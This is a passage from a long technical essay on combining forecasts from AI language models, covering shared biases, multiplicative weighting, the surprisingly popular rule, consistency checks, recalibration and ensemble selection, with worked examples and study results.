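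A lean towards yes can be hard to distinguish from hedging, which means staying too close to 50%. If most questions resolve no, a hedging forecaster's probabilities will be too high on average even without a lean towards yes. But if the forecaster were only hedging, half of the events they put at 50% would still happen. Events that Spiro's models gave about a 50% chance typically happened less often than that, so hedging alone doesn't explain the bias.

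The models may have picked up some of their biases from people. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, the biases of Metaculus's human forecasters varied across topics in much the same way as the models' biases (a correlation of 0.87). This comparison covers only five topics, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

Overconfidence is another error that AI forecasters share. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write that language models often have calibration problems as forecasters. The small models that Begin and colleagues tested usually gave confidence levels of 90% to 100%, although the main one was right only about 70% of the time.

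Larger models can be overconfident too. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast questions from Manifold without searching the web. On 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the mean of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The mean forecast was no better than chance at separating events that happened from those that didn't, so nearly all of the extra 0.063 came from unwarranted confidence. This test was unusually hard, because most forecasting systems can read the news.

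Other systems hedge too much rather than being overconfident. AIA Forecaster's developers found this in their models, and their system's final statistical adjustment pushes forecasts away from 50%. Whether a model is overconfident or hedges may therefore depend on the evidence and instructions it gets as well as on its training.

Overconfidence and hedging can produce large shared errors on individual questions even when the average bias is zero, so they can look less harmful than a lean towards yes. Suppose half the events in a series have a 70% chance and half have a 30% chance, and ninety-five members forecast 90% for the first group and 10% for the second. Their errors average zero across the series, but on each question all ninety-five are 20 points off in the same direction, as in the standing example. Five calibrated members would move the mean by only one point, from 90% to 89% or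 from 10% to 11%.

Measures of average bias miss this kind of error. To correct it, a calibrated minority has to push the forecast down on some questions and up on others, so subtracting the same amount from every forecast would not help.

### Does a calibrated minority exist?

None of Spiro's three models could have taken the place of the five calibrated members, though Claude came closest. Spiro sorted forecasts into ten groups by probability and compared the probabilities in each group with how often the events happened. The average gap was 8 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemini. But Claude was also biased towards yes, so giving it all the weight would have reduced the bias only from 11 points to 7.

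Douven's fifteen models did no better. A calibrated forecaster should expect a Brier score of 0.25 or better, because even a forecaster who knows nothing about particular events can achieve that. On Douven's first set of 208 questions, every model scored worse than 0.25, from 0.273 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.413 for Mistral 7B. Bad luck could explain the gap between the best score and 0.25, but most of the other gaps are too large for that.

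The models' accuracy rankings also changed from one set of questions to another. The rankings on the 208 questions and on the 94 later ones had a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models at first, rose from fourteenth to sixth. Forty-eight questions were in both sets, which should have made the rankings more alike.

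Much of this instability may come from memorization rather than luck. The training data of newer models included the outcomes of many of the earlier questions, and most models were considerably more accurate on questions that resolved before their training data ended. A developer who used old questions to pick the "good minority" could end up with the models that had memorized the most answers.

Douven also trained a simple statistical rule to combine the fifteen forecasts. The rule's weights had almost no relation to the models' individual accuracy (a correlation of −0.08) but tended to be larger for models whose errors differed from the other models' errors (0.48). This suggests that a member can be useful because it errs differently, even if it is not especially accurate. With only fifteen models, though, a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance.

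Metaculus's tournaments offer better evidence that some AI forecasters stay ahead. Metaculus picks a team of ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, then tests the team on questions that the professionals do answer. In summer 2026 the team trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while the combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. If accuracy were mostly luck, the team would have lost its advantage on the new questions. These bots search for news and often combine several models, so they differ in many more ways than Douven's models, which all answered the same short prompt.

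The ten bots are an accurate minority, but they aren't necessarily calibrated. They may score higher because they find better information, and could still share a small bias with the others. Metaculus's team scores combine calibration with information, so they don't measure calibration separately.

The AI models don't seem to split into rival camps with opposing biases, as partisans did in the Iowa markets. A model like Grok 4, whose forecasts differ more from the others', doesn't necessarily lean the opposite way and may just make mistakes on different questions. Begin and colleagues found a negative error correlation (−0.33), but only between ordinary copies and copies they had told to bet against the truth.

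Spiro's three models all forecast too high. If a developer added one perfectly calibrated model and averaged the four forecasts, the ensemble would still be 8 points too high.

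## How can an ensemble tell which members are accurate?

A developer who knew which of those four models was calibrated could give it all the weight. That model is easiest to find when questions resolve quickly, because the developer can then compare each model's forecasts with what happened.

### Reweighting after every outcome

Multiplicative weighting makes this comparison one question at a time. Every member starts with the same weight, and the ensemble's forecast is the weighted mean of the members' forecasts. When a question resolves, the developer multiplies each member's weight by the probability the member gave to what happened, then divides all the weights by their total so they add up to 100% again.

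In the standing example, the five start with 5% of the weight and the first forecast is 69%. If the event doesn't happen, each group's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave that outcome, which was 30% for the ninety-five and 50% for the five. The weights become 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the five's share rises to 0.025 out of 0.310, or 8.1%. If the event happens, their share falls to 3.6%.

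This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence. It treats each member's weight as the probability that the member's forecasts are the right ones, and the weight rises when the member gave the outcome a higher probability than the ensemble did.

Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that money moves between Kelly bettors in exactly the same way. If the hundred members have $1 each and bet by the Kelly rule at a price of 69%, the five's combined $5 becomes $8.06 when the event doesn't happen and $3.62 when it does. Each member's share of the money therefore reflects its record, without anyone having to run the calculation. In one of their simulations, a hundred bettors had fixed beliefs scattered between 0% and 100%. After an event had happened 10 times in 15, most of the money belonged to bettors whose beliefs were close to two thirds, so the price had moved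 toward the observed frequency although no bettor had changed their belief.

The result depends on traders betting only part of their wealth on each question. If the five bet everything, as Manski's risk-neutral traders do, they would go bankrupt the first time the event happened.

### How much can the ensemble lose while it learns?

Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market's total log loss exceeds any member's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that member's starting share of the money. If *N* members start with equal shares, the market's total log loss is at most ln *N* higher than the best member's, or about 4.6 higher with a hundred members.

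The proof is short. Call the market's total loss *L* and the member's *L*ᵢ. After any number of questions, the member's share of the money is

*w* · exp(*L* − *L*ᵢ).

A share cannot be more than 1, so *L* − *L*ᵢ cannot be more than ln(1/*w*).

The five identical members count as one member with a weight of 5%, so in the standing example the limit is ln 20, or 3.0, however many questions there are. Over 1,000 questions, a simple average that always says 69% would typically lose about 78 more than the five. The guarantee holds however the outcomes arise, even if an adversary chooses them.

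However, it only compares the ensemble with its best member. If all the members forecast too high, as Spiro's three models did, the weight can only move to a member that is still too high. "Best" means lowest log loss, which can favour a biased member. For example, the earlier forecaster whose probabilities were informative but 15 points too high would gain about 0.096 in log weight per question relative to a calibrated member who always says 50%, and the ensemble would end up 15 points too high as well.

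### How many questions does it take?

The weights are easiest to follow on a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition. Each time the event doesn't happen, the five gain ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 on the ninety-five. Each time it happens, they lose ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34. On average they gain 0.087 per question. They start ln 19, or 2.94, behind, so they need about 34 resolved questions to reach equal weight, when the forecast is 60%. After about 68 questions they have 95% of the weight and the forecast is 51%.

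Luck can delay this greatly. The change from a single question typically differs from the average change by 0.42, nearly five times the average. After 34 questions, the five could easily have anything from 8% to 92% of the weight. After 68, the biased majority still has about a one-in-five chance of having more than half. A developer would need about 120 questions for a 95% chance that the five are ahead.

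Smaller biases take much longer to detect:

| Majority's forecast | Five's average gain per question | Questions to equal weight | Questions to 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 13 | 26 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 34 | 68 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 140 | 290 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 590 | 1,170 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the wait. Spiro's 568 questions, which took more than six years to resolve, would be slightly too few to bring the five level with a majority that says 55%. The longer wait does limited harm because a small bias does little damage on each question. In every row, the total damage from waiting is at most 3.0.

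### Linked questions and changing members

These counts assume that each outcome is separate evidence. But an election can settle many questions in one night, and they may all go the same way. If ten questions in the standing example are linked like this, the five calibrated members' share of the weight falls from 5% to 0.2% if all ten events happen, and rises to 90% if none does. The weights then depend almost entirely on one coin flip. The guarantee still holds, but the "best member" may just have been lucky once. A developer who spots the link can divide the change in log weight by ten, which treats the group as a single question and makes learning correspondingly slower.

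A good record can also go out of date. Suppose that after 200 questions the five have nearly all the weight. Their developer then updates them and they start forecasting 70%, while an update to the ninety-five makes them calibrated. The ninety-five would need about 166 more questions, on average, to match the five's weight.

Cautious betting is one way to keep the weights flexible. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated traders who bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, which left money more evenly spread. The price then depended more on recent outcomes than on old ones, with an outcome from 17 rounds earlier counting about half as much as the latest. The price also kept fluctuating when the true frequency never changed. Caution also slows the shift in weights. In the running example, if all the members bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the five need roughly 120 questions to draw level instead of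 34.

A new version of a model has no track record, and old questions are an unreliable test because it may have memorised their outcomes. Xu and colleagues warn that the evidence supplied with a question may also contain information from after the forecast date. The developer can give the new version its predecessor's weight in the ensemble, but that assumes the update did not change the model's errors.

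A member's record may also apply only to one subject. Bossaerts and colleagues found little carry-over between questions when the topics ranged from epidemics to finance. In the markets on whether experiments would replicate, however, all the questions were on related subjects, and a trader's behaviour in one market was a useful guide to the others. An ensemble could keep separate weights for each subject, but it would then have fewer questions from which to estimate each set.

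### The surprisingly popular answer

Some questions take decades to resolve, and others, such as what would have happened under a different policy, never do. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find a well-informed minority without knowing any outcomes. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

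Their main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. In a simple model of this question, 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 67% vote yes given that it isn't. People know both figures but not which case is true, so everyone predicts a yes vote between the two. Yes voters predict 86% and no voters predict 71%, which averages 81% across all voters. Only 67% vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is correct.

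The predictions supply information that votes and stated confidence cannot. Prelec and colleagues constructed a second case, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), in which both of those are identical to the first:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
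| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Any rule that used only votes and confidence would give the same answer to both questions, so it would get one of them wrong.

On 490 real questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. Another set of questions, about the prices of artworks, involved a one-sided bias much like the running example's. Most art is cheap, and people who couldn't judge a work relied on that fact, so the panel counted it once for every member. An art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about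 25%.

The rule works only if some members know the right answer and the others underestimate how many do. Suppose a developer asks the hundred members whether events like those in the standing example happen more than 60% of the time. Ninety-five say yes and five correctly say no. If the five predict a 95% yes vote and the ninety-five predict 99%, "no" gets more votes than predicted and the rule picks it. If the ninety-five instead predict 90%, "yes" gets more votes than predicted and the rule picks the wrong answer, so the result can depend on a few percentage points in the majority's predictions.

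The rule also can't supply information that no member has, so in the standing example, asking the hundred members about a particular event would achieve nothing.

### Does the rule work on language models?

*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapted the idea to a single model. Goel divided the probability that the model gave an answer after reading the question by the probability that it gave the same answer after reading only a question mark. This favours an answer like The Hague over Amsterdam, because a model is more likely to produce Amsterdam whatever the question. The method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 models by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. But these are old models, and the method compares two probabilities from one model, so it doesn't test whether an ensemble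 contains an informed minority.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested the rule itself in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, for yes-or-no answers and for predictions of how other language models would answer. They drew 25 samples of each from every model. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended, the rule was right 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. Neither majority voting nor pooling all five models did better.

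This is weak evidence against the rule, because individual answers to these questions were right only 49% to 53% of the time. If no member has any information about the outcome, there is no accurate minority to identify. The test also provides little evidence about systems that can search for news.

On BoolQ, a set of factual questions that the models answered fairly well, the rule also made little difference. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Reversing the majority answer would have worked about as well, because each model's majority was wrong on 71% to 91% of these questions. The exam's creators had filtered out questions that leading models could answer, which helps explain why models did worse than guessing.

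The more worrying finding is that models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether an answer was correct. A rule built on such predictions works only when the majority mispredicts the vote, because no answer can be surprisingly popular if every member predicts the vote exactly.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its model of language-model ensembles, a version of the surprisingly popular rule gives the right answer a smaller expected lead than majority voting does. This version estimates members' predictions of each other's answers from how their answers matched on other questions, instead of asking for the predictions. In a simulation with four members who were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on two-choice questions, majority voting was right 85% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 80%. But the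 proof assumes that all members do at least as well as guessing and that their errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. The rule is meant to correct shared misconceptions, which violate the independence assumption.

### Judging members by how often they agree

Ai and colleagues also found a way to estimate accuracy from agreement alone. If two members answer two-choice questions correctly with probabilities *x* and *y*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

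*a* = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*).

Three members give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 58% and 56% of questions, the members must be right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, assuming they do better than guessing. The best weight for the vote of a member with accuracy *x* is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The weights here are 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so the most accurate member can outvote the other two.

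Weights learned this way beat majority voting in nearly all the ensembles that Ai and colleagues tried, but the gains were modest. With four fairly strong models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.4%, while the best single model scored 91.0%. Accuracy rose from 17% to 25% on questions where at least two of the four had chosen the same wrong answer, which makes a question hard for any vote.

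The method fails completely in the running example. If the members must answer yes or no, the ninety-five always say yes, and the five, who think the chances are even, in effect answer at random. Both groups are right half the time. But the ninety-five always agree with one another, so the method estimates that they are always right. The five agree with any other member only half the time, so it treats their answers as guesses and gives them no weight.

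Models can also agree when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance (up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A method that assumes independent errors would count agreement from such shared habits as evidence of accuracy.

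Still, agreement between different models can be good evidence on other tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that using such agreement was the best way to choose among twelve answers from one strong model on every reasoning benchmark that left room for improvement. It attributes this to the models' less correlated errors. Reasoning problems often have many possible wrong answers, so models that err independently will rarely choose the same one. On a yes-or-no question, however, all the models that are wrong give the same answer.

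Asking members how confident they are is unlikely to do better. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked a model 20 times whether it could answer a question, and compared the results with the average of one such self-assessment from each of many models. The many-model average usually predicted whether that model would be right better than its own 20 self-assessments did, and otherwise about as well. Models' self-assessments therefore seem to reflect how hard a question is, but little about each model's particular strengths. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on members predicting when they will beat the others, such as Luo and colleagues' wagers.

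### Consistency as a substitute for accuracy

Even if nobody will know the outcome for years, a developer can check whether a member's forecasts are consistent with each other. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the chance that two events both happen should equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues built ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They scored each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the contradictory forecasts in an LMSR market. They then compared these scores with Brier scores on resolved questions, excluding forecasters that did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

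| Check | Correlation with Brier score, prediction-site questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities multiply correctly | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, though some consistency checks predicted accuracy much better than others. Part of the relationship arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Even error rates on MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting, correlated with Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The combined checks were somewhat more informative than MMLU error rates, but the study compared only a few forecasters.

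Consistency checks would expose the ninety-five if they said 70% to every question. They would give a candidate a 70% chance of winning and a 70% chance of not winning, for a total of 140%. Real models make similar errors. For o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 58% of the question pairs from prediction sites had a contradiction at least as serious as giving two opposite events probabilities that add up to 110%. If the lean towards yes that Spiro measured comes from how questions are worded, a developer could detect it with these checks without waiting for outcomes.

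But forecasts of 70% for the candidate and 30% for the opponent would pass the same check, just as biased market prices can add up to $1. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks, including the one on opposites.

Paleka and colleagues found that making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate either. They adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, which would turn 70% for both an event and its opposite into 50% for each. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. Training for consistency is therefore risky, since a model could learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

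### A small set of trusted answers

A developer who can verify a few answers needs to know how much they help identify the accurate members. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a more general version of this problem, in which some fraction of a dataset comes from the source of interest and the rest could be anything, including data that an adversary chose to mislead.

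If half the data or less are genuine, no method can be sure of finding the single right answer, because the false data could be an exact but shifted copy of the genuine data, and nothing in the dataset would distinguish the two. But Charikar and colleagues proved that, for a wide range of problems, a method can produce a short list of answers with at least one close to the truth. False data that resemble the genuine data do little harm, while false data that look very different form a separate cluster that adds another answer to the list. The list is longer when the genuine fraction is smaller.

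The ensemble can then use verified data to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect that choosing among *m* candidates takes a number of verified data points proportional to log *m*. Suppose there are twenty candidates, one of them right, and each wrong one has an even chance of passing any given check. Each check eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and after ten checks there is about a 2% chance that any wrong candidate is left.

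An ensemble's developer could use the same approach by grouping members with similar forecasts and using the verified answers to choose between the groups. In the running example, there would be only two groups, one forecasting 70% and the other 50%. The number of members in each group would no longer matter, so the five would not start at a 19-to-1 disadvantage.

Even so, a developer cannot choose between them using a handful of outcomes, because each outcome provides so little evidence about a probability. Telling a 50% rate from a 70% rate with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 60 resolved questions, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,100. A few verified answers are much more useful on questions of fact, where a group can be plainly right or wrong each time.

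The chosen answer also can't be more accurate than the best entry on the list. When 5% of the data are genuine, Charikar and colleagues' upper bound on the error in estimating an average is proportional to about 4.5 times the spread of the genuine data. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that earlier methods could produce only such coarse lists, which left a large error even after the trusted data were used to pick the best entry.

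The theory also requires the verified data to come from the same source as the genuine data. In forecasting, short-term questions resolve first. Members that do well on next month's questions could do poorly on questions about the next decade, just as market prices are less reliable for distant events, and the developer would have to wait most of a decade to find out.

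## Does averaging or weighting AI forecasts correct a shared bias?

A developer who can't wait that long for outcomes can still combine the members' forecasts with a fixed formula. Fixed formulas can reduce random error, but the usual ones do little to correct a bias that 95 of 100 members share. Rules fitted to past outcomes do better, and one of them, recalibration, can remove the bias even if no member is calibrated.

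### Fixed formulas

In the standing example, the mean forecast is 69% and the median is 70%. A trimmed mean discards the same number of forecasts from each end and averages the rest. Dropping the ten highest and the ten lowest removes all five calibrated members, so it also gives 70%. The median and the trimmed mean protect a forecast from a few members with wild errors, but here the few members that differ from the rest are the calibrated ones.

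Another common rule averages log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. A 70% chance is odds of 7 to 3, and its log-odds are ln(7/3), or 0.85. The rule averages the *N* members' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability:

p̂ = σ((1/*N*) · Σ ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)).

Averaging log-odds gives confident forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does. Forecasts of 99% and 50% have a mean of 74.5%, while averaging their log-odds gives 91%. A 50% forecast has log-odds of zero, so including it can only pull the result toward 50%. In the running example, the result is 69.1%, slightly worse than the simple mean.

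### Extremising

An average of good forecasts is often too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises the chance to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who had both would put the odds at 49 to 9, or 84%. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

Extremising tries to make up the difference by pushing the average forecast, p̄, away from 50%:

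p̂ = p̄ᵃ / (p̄ᵃ + (1 − p̄)ᵃ), with *a* greater than 1.

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by *a*. *Crowd Prediction Systems* used *a* = 1.5 for a large crowd of human forecasters. In the standing example, that value would raise the 69% to 77% and the Brier score from 0.286 to 0.322, which is worse than any single member's. Extremising helps when the members have more information together than their average reflects. The hundred members have no information about particular events, so extremising only magnifies their bias.

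Extremising has had mixed results with AI ensembles. *AIA Forecaster*, whose models hedged, got its best Brier score by extremising the mean forecast. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying the log-odds of an ensemble's mean forecasts by √3 slightly worsened the Brier score, from 0.152 to 0.154. A developer therefore needs some resolved questions even to know whether to extremise.

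### Weighting and selecting members

A weighted mean gives each member a weight *w*ᵢ:

p̂ = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Weighting members in inverse proportion to their Brier scores is simple, but it barely changes the forecast in the standing example. The calibrated members score 0.25 and the biased ones 0.29, so each calibrated member gets only 1.16 times the weight of a biased one, and the forecast falls from 69% to 68.8%. Most of a Brier score comes from the unpredictability of the events, which is the same for every member, so even large differences in skill change the score little.

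Steeper weights correct more of the bias. *Crowd Prediction Systems* gave the most accurate person in its large crowd about 16 times the weight of the median person. If each of the five calibrated members counted 16 times as much as a biased member, the forecast would be 61%, and more than half of the bias would remain.

A developer can also keep only the members with the best records. Selecting the five calibrated members brings the forecast to 50%. After 50 resolved questions, there is about a 90% chance that these five have a better average Brier score than the others. If they don't, the developer selects only biased members and the forecast is 70%.

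Real records are noisier than this, because skill differs less between people and can change. Among the ordinary forecasters in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and their rank in the next was only 0.38 when they stated probabilities, and 0.20 when they traded in a market.

### Recalibration

If all hundred members forecast 70%, no weighted average could produce 50%. Recalibration can, because it compares the ensemble's past forecasts with what happened. If half of the events the ensemble forecast at 70% happened, recalibration changes its next 70% forecast to 50%.

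Developers often use a form called Platt scaling:

p̂ = σ(*a* · ln(p̄/(1 − p̄)) + *b*).

They choose the values of *a* and *b* that best fit past outcomes. The number *b* moves every forecast up or down. The number *a* moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is between 0 and 1. In the running example, *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.80 turn 69% into 50%.

The same formula can correct shared overconfidence. In the earlier example, the ensemble's mean was 89% for events with a 70% chance and 11% for events with a 30% chance. Setting *a* to about 0.4 and *b* to zero corrects both. The version in *AIA Forecaster* leaves forecasts near 50% almost unchanged, so it would not correct a lean towards yes.

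Recalibration needs few outcomes when the bias is large and constant. In the standing example, the simplest form of recalibration forecasts the share of past events that happened. After *n* resolved questions, this share typically differs from 50% by 50/√*n* percentage points, which adds 0.25/*n* to the expected Brier score. The uncorrected mean adds 0.036, so recalibration does better on average after seven questions.

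Recalibration also does better than multiplicative weighting until about 100 questions have resolved, even though weighting can use five perfectly calibrated members. After that, weighting does better because it only has to choose between 70% and 50%, while recalibration has to estimate the rate.

A shared bias as small as five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score, so recalibrating on fewer than about 100 questions would add more error than it removed.

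| Rule | Forecast in the standing example | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 69% | 0.286 |
| Median | 70% | 0.290 |
| Trimmed mean (a tenth off each end) | 70% | 0.290 |
| Mean of log-odds | 69.1% | 0.286 |
| Mean, extremised with *a* = 1.5 | 77% | 0.322 |
| Each calibrated member weighted 16 times | 61% | 0.262 |
| The five calibrated members only | 50% | 0.250 |
| Mean, recalibrated on many outcomes | 50% | 0.250 |

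### Markets and polls of people

The most thorough comparison of prediction markets with statistical combination used human forecasters, in a geopolitical tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) covers two seasons, in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events. Researchers randomly assigned them to trade in an order-book market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll", alone or in teams.

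Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls, as the marginal-trader hypothesis would predict. But team polls, which involved no trading, beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The researchers applied all three adjustments together, and team members could also share information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recalibration.

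Market prices also don't reflect everything traders know. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) had traders in the same tournament state a probability before each order. Combining these probabilities with market prices produced better forecasts than the prices alone.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* tested whether a small group of proven forecasters could beat a large crowd. At the end of each season, the organisers picked the top 2% of forecasters. In the fourth season, 261 of these elite forecasters and 834 others forecast the same 136 questions in separate LMSR markets and team polls. The Brier scores below range from 0 to 2, and a constant 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

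| System | Large crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| LMSR market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, simple mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Team poll, weighted and extremised | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The elite crowds were a third the size of the large crowd but forecast clearly better under both systems. The simple mean of their forecasts beat even the most sophisticated combination of the large crowd's. Randomly chosen pairs of elite teams, totaling 24 to 28 people, averaged 0.176. The differences between markets and polls were small enough to be due to chance.

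This is strong evidence that selecting accurate forecasters helps, but not that a calibrated minority can correct a biased majority. The large crowds were about as well calibrated as the elite ones. The elite groups' advantage came entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. The organisers also kept the two groups apart, so the results don't show whether elite forecasters could have moved a larger crowd's forecast.

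Even the elite market, made up entirely of proven forecasters, was miscalibrated, with prices too close to 50%. Moving them away from 50% with a one-line extremising formula (*a* = 1.32) would have improved the Brier score from 0.173 to 0.161. The same value of *a* also worked best on the previous season's LMSR market.

### Fixed and learned combinations of language models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with AI forecasters, took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. As Douven recounts, the median's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. With 31 questions, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Any gain from the median came from cancelling random error and ignoring outlying forecasts.

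Fixed formulas for combining forecasts did badly in Douven's experiment. On the 94 questions whose outcomes the fifteen models could not have memorised, the median scored 0.343, worse than the mean's 0.313. The mean of log-odds did worse still, as one would expect when models are overconfident, because it gives confident forecasts more influence.

Two combiners that Douven trained on 160 earlier questions did better, and both beat all fifteen members. The statistical rule mentioned earlier, a logistic regression, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. The regression gave nine members negative weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the ensemble's forecast.

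Douven attributes the regression's improvement over the simple mean to differences between the models' errors, which partly explain it. On a measure of discrimination where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the regression scored 0.63 and the mean 0.50. But a constant forecast of 50%, which uses none of the fifteen models, would have had a Brier score of 0.25, seven eighths of the way from the mean's score to the regression's. The regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so it must have gained most on questions where the mean was badly wrong. A less confident forecaster would gain in the same way. Douven didn't compare the regression with a recalibrated mean, which would have been the natural comparison.

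A much simpler rule did nearly as well. Douven used a search program to look for short formulas that imitated the neural network, and one of them was

p̂ = σ(Gemini Pro's forecast − Claude Haiku's forecast).

It scored 0.243. The difference between two probabilities is always between −1 and 1, so this formula's forecasts stay between 27% and 73%, which rules out extreme overconfidence. Subtraction also cancels any bias that the two models share equally. Two of the biased members in the standing example would give σ(0.7 − 0.7), or 50%, which is correct there because half of the events happen, but would be too high for rarer events.

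### Choosing members that err differently

Aitchison and colleagues give a clearer example of a forecast improving when the combined models make different errors. They took a weighted mean of the models' forecasts, limited the result to between 5% and 95%, and scored it on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made very similar forecasts, and combining them gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the researchers' own fine-tuned model raised the gain to about 2.7 points.

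They then scored all 101 possible teams of five forecasts with at most three from any model. Excluding Grok 4 from the best team made its score 1.7 points worse, even with the best replacement. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made it less than 0.1 points worse. The researchers picked and scored the best team on the same 113 questions, so these numbers are probably somewhat too favorable.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) gives a method for choosing ensemble members for true-or-false questions. The paper proves that if models err independently, the best ensemble consists of the most accurate ones. When errors are correlated, a weaker model can add more than another strong one that makes the same mistakes as those already chosen. The method adds one model at a time, choosing whichever provides the most new information about the right answer.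 On a medical exam, a general exam and a set of film reviews, it beat choosing models by accuracy.

Even an unlimited number of models has a minimum error rate if their errors are correlated. With models of accuracy α, Turkmen and colleagues give it as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here ρ is the correlation between hidden variables that determine whether each model errs, so it isn't quite the error correlation used so far. For models that are right 80% of the time, the minimum error rate is 9% if ρ is 0.4 and 16% if it is 0.7.

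This method selects members who have knowledge the others lack, and calibration alone doesn't count. It would not find the five in the standing example, because a member who always gives the same forecast, whether 50% or 70%, provides no information about any particular event.

### Two weaker models against a stronger one

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, ran a much larger experiment with forecasts from ForecastBench. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each of which had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they asked whether two weaker models could together match the best one. Their main rule multiplies each model's forecast by a weight and adds the results:

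p̂ = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂, capped at 100%.

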